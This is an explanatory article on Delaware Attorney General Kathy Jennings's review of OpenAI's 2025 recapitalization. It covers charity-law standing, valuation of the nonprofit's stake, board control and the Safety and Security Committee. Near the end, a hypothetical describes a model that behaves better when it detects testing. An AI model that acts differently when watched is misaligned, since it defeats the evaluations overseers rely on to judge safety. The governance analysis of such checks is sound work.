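# Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings's review of OpenAI's restructuring

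## OpenAI's nonprofit and Delaware's legal power over it

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation chartered in Delaware. It later built a large business under the nonprofit, and in 2024 it set out to reorganize that business so that investors could hold ordinary shares. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's Attorney General, opened a review of the plan on October 9, 2024. On October 28, 2025, she issued a Statement of No Objection, agreeing not to oppose the reorganization on conditions about control, safety and the nonprofit's access to technology (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Her power to do this came from charity law, which was mostly made by judges and is in parts centuries old, and not from any law about artificial intelligence.

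### The nonprofit and the business beneath it

The founders' lawyer filed the certificate of incorporation of OpenAI, Inc. on December 8, 2015. A copy is attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's charity registry. Under the certificate, the nonprofit exists to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence." The technology is to benefit the public, the nonprofit is to open-source it "when applicable," and nobody may profit privately. The certificate irrevocably dedicates the nonprofit's property to these purposes. If the nonprofit dissolves, any assets left after it pays its debts must go to another tax-exempt charity or to a government for public use.

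The nonprofit has no stock. Under its original bylaws, the sitting directors were its only members and had the exclusive right to elect and remove directors.

The 2015 certificate does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The reference to AGI came later. *An Open Letter*, Not For Private Gain's April 2025 appeal against the reorganization, quotes the purpose in the nonprofit's articles as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." OpenAI and both state governments now call this the mission.

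Donations did not cover the cost of pursuing OpenAI's mission, so in 2019 the board created a for-profit company, OpenAI, L.P., under its own control. GPT-3, released the next year, took over 17,000 times the computing power of 2018's GPT-1, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from the company's lawyers to California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta. Investors and employees could earn returns from the new company up to a cap, and any profit beyond the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit also moved some of its assets into the company in exchange for a capped stake that, the lawyers wrote, matched an independent valuation. OpenAI warned investors that the duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit. The lawyers were rebutting critics and had reason to present the arrangement favorably, but they also quoted former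 employees on the other side of the dispute who had called nonprofit control a "fundamental safeguard."

By 2024 the caps had become an obstacle to raising money. OpenAI told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because it could not offer them conventional equity, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change of structure. In December 2024 the company announced that its for-profit business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) and that the nonprofit would no longer oversee it. In May 2025, after discussions with both attorneys general, OpenAI kept the PBC plan but said that the nonprofit would stay in control.

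A PBC is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Delaware law requires its directors to balance that purpose against the interests of shareholders and of other people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Courts have only begun to interpret this duty. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, issued its first written decision on the duties of PBC directors when control of the company changes hands. It held that they must consider more than value for stockholders, as the law firm Richards Layton reported in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026). But directors who must balance the mission against profit don't have to put the mission first, so a PBC free of the nonprofit would have had considerable room to favor its investors. The fight was therefore much more about control than about the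 new corporate form.

### Who can sue for a charity

Delaware's General Corporation Law covers nonprofit corporations as well as businesses, according to Independent Sector's *State laws for charitable organizations* (2016). Delaware's courts define the fiduciary duties of their directors, who must act with care and loyalty, in this case toward the nonprofit's mission and the public it serves. These duties come from Delaware law even though OpenAI's offices are in California. Even the agreement that Bonta signed with the company, the California Department of Justice's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), refers to the boards' fiduciary duties "under Delaware law."

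Shareholders can sue directors who betray an ordinary company, but a charity has no shareholders. English courts began enforcing charitable trusts in the fifteenth century, and the attorney general gradually became the main guardian of charitable property, according to *State Attorneys General Powers and Responsibilities* (2021), a handbook from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). American states inherited this arrangement after some early resistance from their courts.

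The Delaware Court of Chancery stated the state's rule most plainly in *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979), which held that only the Attorney General could sue to enforce a charitable trust. Howard Hughes had founded a medical research charity and kept sole control of it as its trustee, then died in 1976 without naming a successor. The Attorney General and the administrator of Hughes's estate sued together over who should run the institute. The court dismissed the administrator because Hughes's powers were not property that his estate could inherit and the administrator had no power to enforce the trust. It reasoned that the people who might benefit from a charity are a large and changing part of the public, that few of them can prove they personally will gain anything, and that if each could sue, the charity would spend its time in court. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Trustees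 of the New Castle Common v. Gordy* (1952) had already made the Attorney General a usual and necessary party to lawsuits over charitable trusts.

The Delaware Department of Justice identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity," a large group whose membership constantly changes. It identifies Jennings as their representative.

The Delaware Supreme Court's 1991 decision in *Oberly v. Kirby* is the leading case on what that representative may do. Four members of the Kirby family, as directors of the family's foundation, approved the sale of its large block of stock in the company Alleghany back to Alleghany. All four owned Alleghany stock, and two sat on the company's board. The Attorney General challenged the deal and asked the court to apply trust law, which all but forbids trustees to deal with themselves. The court refused and held that a founder who sets up a corporation instead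 of a trust gets the more flexible rules of corporate law. Under those rules, a deal in which directors have an interest can stand if it is fair.

The court added that because a charitable corporation has a limited purpose, its directors have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the corporation's assets. The corporation has no power to take an action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to that purpose. If directors have a personal interest in a deal, no independent committee has approved it, and the Attorney General considers it harmful, the Attorney General has both the power and the duty to bring it before a court. An Attorney General who does not challenge such a deal would "effectively ratify it on behalf of the beneficiaries."

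The Attorney General nevertheless lost. The directors had the burden of proving that the deal was fair, but they won without presenting a case of their own because the evidence from the Attorney General's witnesses showed that it was. The court compared the price with what the foundation could have obtained elsewhere, not with what the stock was worth to the buyer, which stood to save $26 million in tax. It also held that the directors had not needed an investment bank's opinion. *Oberly* gave Jennings standing, but it was not an encouraging precedent for a challenge over price.

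### What Jennings could do, and what she could not

Jennings could ask OpenAI for information, negotiate, and sue the nonprofit's directors in the Court of Chancery. There she could have asked a judge to block or unwind the deal, or to hold directors liable for losses. She could not forbid the deal herself. In a footnote about charitable trusts, the Delaware Supreme Court rejected the idea that an attorney general has unreviewable power to approve or set aside a tainted transaction. The Attorney General "represents the beneficiaries but he is not himself a beneficiary," and the court makes the decision.

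Either side could have won a lawsuit over the December 2024 plan. Under *Oberly*, the Attorney General bears the burden of proof when an independent committee has approved a deal, and OpenAI maintained that most of the nonprofit's directors were independent. But the same passage requires courts to review a charity's deal more closely than a business's, and it treats the committee's approval as void if the deal clearly threatens the charity's purpose. Not For Private Gain argued that giving up control of AGI development was such a threat. OpenAI replied, in substance, that a company unable to raise money would fall behind richer rivals with no charitable mission, and would then do nothing for humanity either. Which argument is better depends on whether the mission requires OpenAI to be among the leaders, and the certificate does not settle that. Jennings had leverage because OpenAI could not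 be sure how a judge would rule.

OpenAI apparently did not need Jennings's permission to restructure. The Urban Institute's *State of the Nonprofit Regulatory Environment in Delaware* lists no defined requirement that a charity notify the state, or submit to review, before selling its assets. The Delaware Code does set out a formal procedure for conversions of hospitals and other healthcare nonprofits, but it does not cover OpenAI. Under that procedure, the Attorney General makes a first determination of how much of the nonprofit's value belongs to the public, subject to the Court of Chancery's approval.

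That explains the odd title of the document Jennings issued. She had the power to sue, not to license the transaction, and she announced that she would not sue over it on the agreed terms. Under the reasoning in *Oberly*, such a decision counts as acceptance on the beneficiaries' behalf, but it cannot supply legal authority that is otherwise missing. A Delaware Court of Chancery case from April 2026, *In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc*, illustrates the difference. A widow asked the court to validate and backdate her election as sole director of her late husband's charity. Jennings's office objected to the earlier date but not to her becoming director. The magistrate still recommended denying the petition, in part because the statute did not allow the widow to bring it.

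### Musk's lawsuit and California's share of the work

Jennings first set out her position in court in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it more than $44 million, sued in federal court in California in August 2024 and asked the judge to halt the reorganization. In December, Jennings filed an amicus brief, a submission from someone who is not a party to the case. In it she said Delaware was watching and investigating the reorganization, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). The judge accepted the brief.

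Jennings does not seem to have backed Musk's request. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that she and Bonta filed papers to protect the public interest rather than to stop the plan, as Musk wanted. That description fits Jennings better than Bonta, whom Musk had drawn into the case as a defendant. Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from the case and took no position on the substance, according to a pseudonymous analysis of the court filings, *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*. Mealey's reported in *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025) that Musk's side welcomed Delaware's investigation but called it late and argued that it could not protect the plaintiffs' own interests.

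It was doubtful that Musk could protect the public's interest instead. In her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. For the purposes of that motion, she accepted that a donor could sue over such a trust, a more generous view than the Delaware court had taken in the Hughes case. Musk's separate claim of self-dealing failed because California law allows such suits only by the Attorney General, the corporation, its current members, directors and officers, and anyone to whom the Attorney General grants "relator status," meaning permission to sue in the state's place. Musk applied for that permission, but Bonta refused it in April 2025, according to OpenAI's court filing, *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).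 The public's claim therefore rested with two elected officials, Jennings and Bonta. Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law, suggested in Wiblin and Chan Loui's *Emergency pod* (2025) that a judge who thought the attorneys general were neglecting their job for political reasons could appoint a "special interest party" to take their place.

Bonta's authority has a different legal basis from Jennings's. California requires any charitable corporation that holds charitable assets or does business in the state to register with its Attorney General. OpenAI registered in August 2017 from an address in Mountain View, about nineteen months after it first received assets, although the form sets a thirty-day deadline. Roughly, Delaware law governs the directors' duties, while California oversees charitable property within its borders. The two roles overlap heavily here because, by OpenAI's description,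 the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its stakes in the for-profit company.

OpenAI never fully conceded California's authority over its restructuring. Its letter to Bonta of May 15, 2025 answered a petition from nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations who wanted the state to intervene. The petitioners had argued that California could disregard the internal affairs doctrine, the rule that a corporation's home state governs relations between the corporation and its directors. OpenAI's lawyers declined to debate that point, the scope of Bonta's authority, or the choice between California and Delaware law, because they saw no benefit in doing so while the company was cooperating with both offices. OpenAI could therefore still raise the objection if cooperation broke down. By November the company was defending the two states' role against Musk, whom it accused of trying to "usurp"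 their authority, as Swift (2025) reported in *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states’ authority over for-profit transition*. These positions don't contradict each other, but having defended the states' authority would make it more awkward for OpenAI to challenge California's later.

### Why control of the PBC mattered to Delaware

Jennings's authority over charities applies to the nonprofit. The PBC is a business whose stockholders can go to court to protect their own interests, and a charity's ownership of some of its shares does not make its directors charity directors. Jennings can influence the PBC by holding the nonprofit's board to its duties when it appoints or removes the PBC's directors or votes its PBC stock.

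*Oberly* gives some idea of how limited this power is when a charity is only an investor. The Attorney General in that case also complained that Fred Kirby, who ran the foundation, had used its shares to vote himself onto companies' boards. The court found nothing wrong with this because no one had shown any threat or harm to the foundation. The December 2024 plan would have made OpenAI's nonprofit a similar shareholder. Jennings could have questioned how the nonprofit managed its stake and spent its money, but not how its directors oversaw the development of AGI, because they would no longer have had that role.

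## The review and the valuation of the nonprofit's share

In October 2024, after news reports that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company, Jennings wrote to its lawyers asking for details and for a chance to review the terms before any deal closed. She said that OpenAI's beneficiaries had an interest in the matter, and that charitable property should not pass into private hands "without due consideration," according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General*. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, responded that under any restructuring the nonprofit would continue to exist and would receive "full value for its current stake" in the business. Both sides therefore agreed from the start that the nonprofit should be compensated for its stake, but they still had to settle what the stake was worth and whether the nonprofit should give up control at all.

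OpenAI's deadline for restructuring gave Jennings leverage. Axios reported that OpenAI had promised investors it would convert within two years or let them take their money back. Even if Jennings had sued and lost, the lawsuit could have delayed the deal past that deadline.

### The change of plan in May 2025

California was asking similar questions. The Markup (2025) reported that one of Bonta's deputies wrote to OpenAI on December 6, 2024, about its restructuring plan, how it would transfer assets out of the nonprofit, and what those assets were worth. Later that month, Jennings disclosed her investigation to the federal court hearing Musk's case, and OpenAI announced the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Almost nothing is public about what her office and OpenAI said to each other over the next four months.

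Outside groups pressed both attorneys general in the meantime. In December, the consumer group Public Citizen urged them to dissolve the nonprofit and give its assets, which the group valued at "well north of $30 billion," to other charities. The California petition of April 2025 asked Bonta to ensure the nonprofit got fair market value. Not For Private Gain followed about two weeks later with its open letter, whose signers included former OpenAI employees, according to Fortune.

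OpenAI reversed course on May 5. There is good evidence that the two offices helped cause the reversal, although most of it comes from Jennings's office, which had reason to claim credit, and from OpenAI, which had reason to flatter officials who could still sue it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the decision followed discussions with both offices and with civic leaders (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. When the deal closed in October, Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI had made "several changes as a result of those discussions," but he did not list them.

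Altman said that raising money would "maybe be easier" if OpenAI were a "fully normal company." This remark is more telling because it did not obviously benefit the company. OpenAI had apparently given up something useful.

OpenAI was also under pressure from Musk's lawsuit, as a federal judge had let some of his claims go to trial a week earlier. Nonprofit control also had a business use. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) recounts a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights, possibly to fend off a hostile takeover. Jennings and Bonta probably mattered most, since they could sue on the public's behalf and hold up a deal that investors were waiting for. But without the correspondence from those months, outsiders can't tell how far OpenAI would have moved on its own.

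### From the new plan to the final terms

Jennings's office did not immediately comment on the May announcement, and she kept the review open. O'Brien and Beaty reported that Taylor would not say how large the nonprofit's stake would be and that he expected the same people to sit on both boards at first. On May 12, Not For Private Gain warned the attorneys general of press reports that OpenAI had not yet decided whether the nonprofit could fire the PBC's directors. Three days later, OpenAI told Bonta that the nonprofit could do so "at any time, for any reason."

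Over the summer, ChatGPT's effect on vulnerable users became part of the review. On September 5, Jennings and Bonta sent OpenAI a joint letter expressing "serious concerns" about the chatbot's safety, especially for children and teenagers. They had already met with the company's legal team, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. The letter followed a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide, both after long exchanges with ChatGPT. "The recent deaths are unacceptable," they wrote, as quoted in Value The Markets' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*.

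A state would normally handle a complaint like this under consumer protection law. Jennings and Bonta also tied it to charity law, writing that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it. On September 11 OpenAI announced that the PBC's charter would require the mission to guide safety decisions. The timing suggests that the letter had some effect, though the parties may have settled that point earlier. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* infers that the private talks and later changes to how ChatGPT responds to users in a mental health crisis persuaded the two officials not to sue, though neither official has said so.

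OpenAI gave formal notice of the recapitalization on October 10 and 13, according to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Bonta signed that agreement on October 27, and Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection the next day. The formal notice came late in the process. Bonta described a year-and-a-half investigation covering both versions of the plan in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), and Jennings described "a long and intensive negotiation."

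In her announcement, Jennings said she had pursued three aims from the beginning: to put the nonprofit's public safety mission before the PBC's financial interests, to keep the nonprofit in control of the PBC, and to ensure that the deal treated the nonprofit fairly, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology. In a later interview for Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures*, she said that the original mission had to continue and that the charity had to be "capitalized sufficiently to fulfill that mission."

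These two statements set different financial tests. A charity has sufficient capital if it can afford to do its work. It gets fair treatment only if it receives what its existing rights are worth, which could be far more than it needs. With $130 billion, the nonprofit would pass the first test by almost any standard, but determining whether it passed the second would require a valuation.

### Why Jennings hired her own bank

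OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest outside investor, had each hired investment banks to advise on the deal, according to *Delaware attorney general reportedly hires a bank to evaluate OpenAI's restructuring plan* (Zeff, 2025). The banks' clients had different interests from the public, because any share of the company that went to the nonprofit could not also go to Microsoft, the employees or other investors. At a valuation of $500 billion, each percentage point of ownership is worth $5 billion. The nonprofit's board had independent financial advisers too, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, but all of its directors except Zico Kolter, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, were also going to sit on the PBC's board.

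Jennings also needed to know whether she had a case. The state's defeat in *Oberly* had shown that a threat to sue over price would be weak if her own expert could not support it.

The Wall Street Journal reported on May 28, 2025, that Jennings was looking for a bank to help her complete an independent valuation of OpenAI's assets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Delaware AG Seeking Bank to Advise on OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). She chose Moelis & Company. She also hired the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman to support Owen Lefkon, the state's director of fraud and consumer protection, in the talks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025). Her spokesperson told the Inquirer that the state seldom intervenes like this and that such cases usually involve nonprofit hospitals.

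Neither Moelis's analysis nor its fee appears to be public. Jennings named the bank in her announcement but did not give its conclusions. Since she decided not to object, Moelis presumably did not tell her that the terms were plainly unfair. It may have found them generous or barely acceptable.

Before the deal, the nonprofit had three main things to value:

- **Equity.** Press reports in 2023 put its direct stake in the for-profit at about 2%.
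- **Profits above the caps.** The nonprofit was entitled to all of them.
- **Control.** The nonprofit's board ran the whole enterprise, and OpenAI had said that AGI technology was reserved for the nonprofit to govern.

Under the December 2024 plan the nonprofit would have lost control, and buyers normally pay extra for control of a company. OpenAI told Bonta that under the May plan there was no reason to value the nonprofit's assets as if control were changing hands, because it was not. That answer is good but may be incomplete. Not For Private Gain called the nonprofit's new powers "a significant downgrade" from its direct management of the old company. If that is right, the nonprofit did give up some control, and a full valuation should have put a price on the loss.

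### The size of the stake

In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that the nonprofit might get a stake worth about $30 billion. That was 19% of OpenAI's most recent valuation, $157 billion, but 9% of the $340 billion valuation it was then seeking from investors. On September 11 OpenAI promised the nonprofit a stake worth more than $100 billion. The nonprofit ultimately received 26%, or about $130 billion, which implies a company worth $500 billion. Microsoft got roughly 27%, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%.

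The dollar value of the nonprofit's stake more than quadrupled between January and October. The nonprofit's percentage share rose much less, and much of the gain came from the company's rising value. Jennings and Bonta may well have negotiated the percentage upward, but nobody has published the successive offers.

In February 2025, Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. That is less than the $130 billion it eventually got, but it was a larger share of the company's value at the time: 29% of the $340 billion valuation or 62% of the $157 billion one, compared with the 26% the nonprofit received. OpenAI dismissed the bid as a sham by a competitor and argued that it was irrelevant because the nonprofit would stay in control. The second argument is stronger, since Musk was offering to buy control, while the nonprofit received its 26% and kept at least the power to appoint the PBC's directors.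 Under the December plan, the bid would have been much harder to dismiss, because the court in *Oberly* had compared the price with what the charity could have obtained elsewhere.

### The lost claim on profits above the caps

OpenAI had presented the profit caps as a way to ensure that humanity, and not only investors, would benefit if AGI proved enormously profitable. The recapitalization removed the caps, and all owners now hold ordinary shares that rise in value together.

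A simplified example shows why this exchange is hard to judge. Suppose the nonprofit's old rights entitled it to 2% of what OpenAI paid out up to the caps and 100% of what it paid out beyond them. The caps in the table are invented, because OpenAI has not disclosed the real ones. The last column assumes that the nonprofit's 26% never shrinks as the PBC issues new shares, and it leaves out the warrant.

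| Total paid to all owners | Old terms, caps of $1 trillion in total | Old terms, caps of $10 trillion in total | New terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.02 trillion | $100 billion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19.02 trillion | $10.2 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The nonprofit does far better under the new terms if OpenAI is very successful, but worse if OpenAI pays out more than about 1.3 times the total of the caps. A fair price therefore depends on how high the caps were, which is secret, and on how likely the largest payouts are, which investors strongly disagree about.

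People who expect AGI to be extraordinarily profitable tend to see the exchange as terrible. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argued that the nonprofit had previously held most of the profit interests in the company. That could be right if the caps were low. OpenAI's answer is partly about timing. Taylor wrote that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives." The nonprofit can use ordinary shares to fund medical research today, but not a claim on profits that may never come. OpenAI also said that investors would not provide enough money under the old structure. If so, the profits above the caps might never have existed.

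Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, written the day after OpenAI announced the $100 billion figure, proposed measuring the loss as the difference between OpenAI's value without the caps, about $500 billion, and what it would have been worth with them. Under this proposal, the nonprofit should receive at least that difference, so $130 billion was enough only if OpenAI would have been worth at least $370 billion with the caps.

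Nobody can observe that number. OpenAI had reported a value of $300 billion by May 2025, while the caps still applied, but investors already expected them to be removed. The method also has a legal weakness. It would give the nonprofit the whole gain from removing the caps, and in *Oberly* the court declined to set the price by what the deal was worth to the buyer. But OpenAI could not remove the caps without the nonprofit's agreement, and an owner in that position can usually bargain for a good part of the gain.

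The nonprofit's shares have risen in value since then. In May 2026 OpenAI's lawyer told the jury in Musk's case that the nonprofit had roughly $200 billion in assets, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Not For Private Gain (2026) gave a similar figure for its equity in September. The increase doesn't settle whether the exchange was fair, since the nonprofit's old rights would presumably have become more valuable too.

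### The warrant

The warrant restores part of the nonprofit's claim on very large gains. The nonprofit will receive more shares if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which requires average growth of about 16.6% a year. If the number of shares stayed the same, the company would then be worth over $5 trillion.

OpenAI describes the warrant as a right to buy shares at a set price, and says the nonprofit gets more equity the further the market price is above that level when the warrant expires. This sounds like a common arrangement in which the holder pays no cash and receives only the gain, in shares. If the warrant covers *N* shares, the set price is *K* and the final price is *S*, the holder gets *N* × (1 − *K*/*S*) shares. That is almost nothing when the final price is just above *K*, and half of *N* when it is twice *K*. OpenAI has not disclosed *N* or confirmed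 that the warrant works this way, so the "significant additional equity" it describes could be 1% of the company or 20%.

Not For Private Gain objects that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed when the public might need caution, and that this could bias the Safety and Security Committee when it decides whether OpenAI may release a model. The worry is reasonable, but the terms OpenAI has described weaken it somewhat. The warrant depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, so the nonprofit gains nothing extra if the price reaches the target early, and it would lose the payment if a disaster later brought the price down. The warrant also adds to a conflict of interest that already existed, since the nonprofit's 26% stake gives it a financial interest in growth, as did its old claim on profits above the caps.

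### Who should hold the money

Public Citizen objected mainly to who would receive the stake. The group believed the nonprofit simply approved what the business wanted, so it wanted any payment to go to new, independent charities. Otherwise, it argued, the nonprofit would become a corporate foundation that gave money away in the company's interest. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, the group's co-president, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit.

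OpenAI argued in its letter to Bonta that with the nonprofit in charge of the PBC, funding for charity would keep pace with the company's revenues and profits. An independent charity that held the same shares would get the same benefit, but it would have no say over how OpenAI develops AGI. Jennings left both the shares and control of the PBC with the nonprofit, whose board members, apart from Kolter, are also directors of the PBC.

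## The conditions Delaware attached

The Statement of No Objection lists in numbered paragraphs what Jennings expected of OpenAI in return for not suing. The Delaware Department of Justice summarized the main conditions in its announcement. Not For Private Gain, which counted 20 concessions to the two attorneys general, cited the Statement paragraph by paragraph in November 2025 and quoted parts of it. The two states' terms largely match, but these two accounts are a more reliable guide to Delaware's terms than the California memorandum.

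Delaware's conditions differ from California's mainly on matters that concern California's own interests. In its September 2026 comparison, Not For Private Gain lists no Delaware counterpart to OpenAI's promise to keep both headquarters in California, or to the clause saying that the nonprofit holds charitable assets there for the benefit of Californians. Only California gets notice before either headquarters leaves the state.

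### Appointing and removing the PBC's directors

The nonprofit controls the PBC through Class N stock, which only it holds. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that, under the PBC's certificate, a single Class N share carries a majority of the votes in any election of directors. The nonprofit therefore appoints every director, however many ordinary shares others own.

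The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell the company or material assets, issue more Class N stock, or weaken that stock's rights. It needs the same approval to create new stock that votes on directors, but the certificate, as quoted in the California Department of Justice's memorandum, makes an exception for additional Class B common stock. This suggests that Class B holders also vote on directors and that the nonprofit outvotes them.

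The nonprofit has less control over removing directors than over appointing them. Jennings announced that it would have the "sole power and authority" to appoint directors, but only "the power" to remove them. Other shareholders can also remove directors, but they need a two-thirds vote and can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months.

Sources disagree about which shares count toward the two-thirds vote needed for removal. Not For Private Gain describes a vote of all the PBC's shareholders, including the nonprofit with its 26%. Fried and Reiter, citing the same article of the certificate, describe a vote of only the shares that the nonprofit does not hold. The table assumes one vote per share, the ownership at closing, and a nonprofit that opposes the removal.

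| | Two-thirds of all shares | Two-thirds of shares outside the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed, as a share of the whole company | 66.7% | 49.3% |
| Votes needed, as a share of the other shareholders' 74% | 90.1% | 66.7% |
| Support needed from employees and other investors (47%) if Microsoft (27%) votes for removal | 84.4% | 47.5% |
| Could they succeed without Microsoft? | No | No, but they would be only 2.3 points short |

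Removal is close to impossible without the nonprofit's consent if its shares count, but if they don't, Microsoft and about half of the remaining votes would be enough. Microsoft can block a removal by itself in either case. Even if the nonprofit's shares count, its protection shrinks as the PBC issues new shares. If its stake fell to 22.3%, which Not For Private Gain considers possible after the March 2026 funding round, the nonprofit's opponents would need about 86% of the other votes.

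Fried and Reiter think the shareholders' power to remove directors has "little bite," because the nonprofit can immediately choose the replacements. On a nine-member board, shareholders could remove three directors in a year without choosing any of their replacements. Not For Private Gain, however, argues that shareholders could use the power against directors they consider too devoted to the mission. Even a failed attempt might make a director more cautious, but the threat is limited as long as the nonprofit wants to defend its appointees.

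Whether the nonprofit board would want to discipline the PBC's directors is less certain. The two boards were almost identical when the deal closed, so the nonprofit board would mostly have been disciplining itself. Not For Private Gain argues that if the directors' main loyalty is to the PBC, the power to hire and fire them is "effectively meaningless" as a check. It would mainly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

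OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance." The overlap also has a precedent, since the nonprofit's directors controlled the old for-profit company themselves, so Fried and Reiter see little change in who holds power. But under the old structure, those directors had a duty only to the mission. They now have a second role in which they must also weigh investors' interests on most matters.

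Delaware requires a modest reduction in the overlap between the nonprofit and PBC boards. Within a year of the recapitalization, at least two nonprofit directors, including the chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), must not sit on the PBC's board. California's version requires the chair and a "current" nonprofit director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which suggests that a sitting director would have to leave the PBC's. Jennings's announcement seems to let OpenAI appoint someone new to the nonprofit's board instead.

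Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each. A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent of management and free of compromising interests, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies.

*The OpenAI Governance Transition*, a favorable analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance of a truly independent nonprofit board above 50%, but Jennings's terms do not require one. According to Not For Private Gain, the nonprofit's board had ten members by September 2026. On a board that size, two independent directors can ask difficult questions and insist that the answers be recorded, but the other eight can outvote them.

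### The mission, the Charter and the safety rule

The PBC must have the same mission as the nonprofit. This was a concession, because OpenAI had not promised in December 2024 that the new company would adopt the mission. The PBC must also follow the principles of OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which cover broadly shared benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation with other institutions.

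The Charter contains an unusual promise, which Not For Private Gain calls the stop-and-assist commitment. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start helping it. The promise makes clear that the mission is for AGI to benefit humanity, whoever builds it. A lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got."

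OpenAI did not put the Charter in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain concludes that the stop-and-assist commitment therefore does not legally bind the company. Jennings still has some leverage over the company because her decision was conditional on use of the Charter. The nonprofit's directors could also replace PBC directors who ignored the Charter.

The vagueness of the promise is probably a bigger problem. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was "value-aligned" and close enough for the promise to apply, and it has not explained how it would carry the promise out. Both states also identify the Charter by its web address, which leaves room for argument about what happens if OpenAI edits the page.

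The safety rule, by contrast, is in the certificate. On "safety and security issues," the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders" or anything else. Delaware law lets a certificate limit a board's usual authority like this. As Fried and Reiter explain, the certificate also provides that directors who follow the rule satisfy their fiduciary duties and cannot be liable for doing so. An investor who lost billions because the PBC shelved a dangerous product would therefore have great difficulty suing the directors.

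On all other matters, the directors do the usual balancing required of a PBC. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other areas where money and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying. If OpenAI considered opposing a safety law that would cost it revenue, the directors could treat the decision as a safety issue, which would make the revenue irrelevant, or as ordinary government relations, which would let them weigh it.

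Fried and Reiter reply that many AI projects involve safety questions, so the rule may reach further than it first appears to. They also note that directors can favor the mission even when they have to balance it against other interests. Delaware law protects a balancing decision if the directors are informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could approve of it. Directors could give profit a weight of 20% or 80%, so outside safety and security, how much weight the mission gets depends on who the directors are.

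### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

The Safety and Security Committee was a committee of the nonprofit's board before the deal, and Jennings required it to stay there instead of moving to the public benefit corporation. It oversees safety and security as OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can demand changes or halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release."

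Its chair may not be a PBC director but can attend all PBC board and committee meetings. The chair also receives everything the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus any additional safety information that goes to them. Kolter is the chair "initially," so the nonprofit could later pick someone else who meets the same test.

To see how the conditions would apply in a difficult case, suppose OpenAI builds a model that stays within every limit in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding when a model is safe to release. The internal Safety Advisory Group, which applies those rules, finds the safeguards sufficient. But the SSC notices that the model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, and doubts that the test results are reliable.

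1. **The committee decides whether the model may go out.** It can ask for more tests, require new safeguards or stop the release. It does not have to show that the model broke any of OpenAI's rules.
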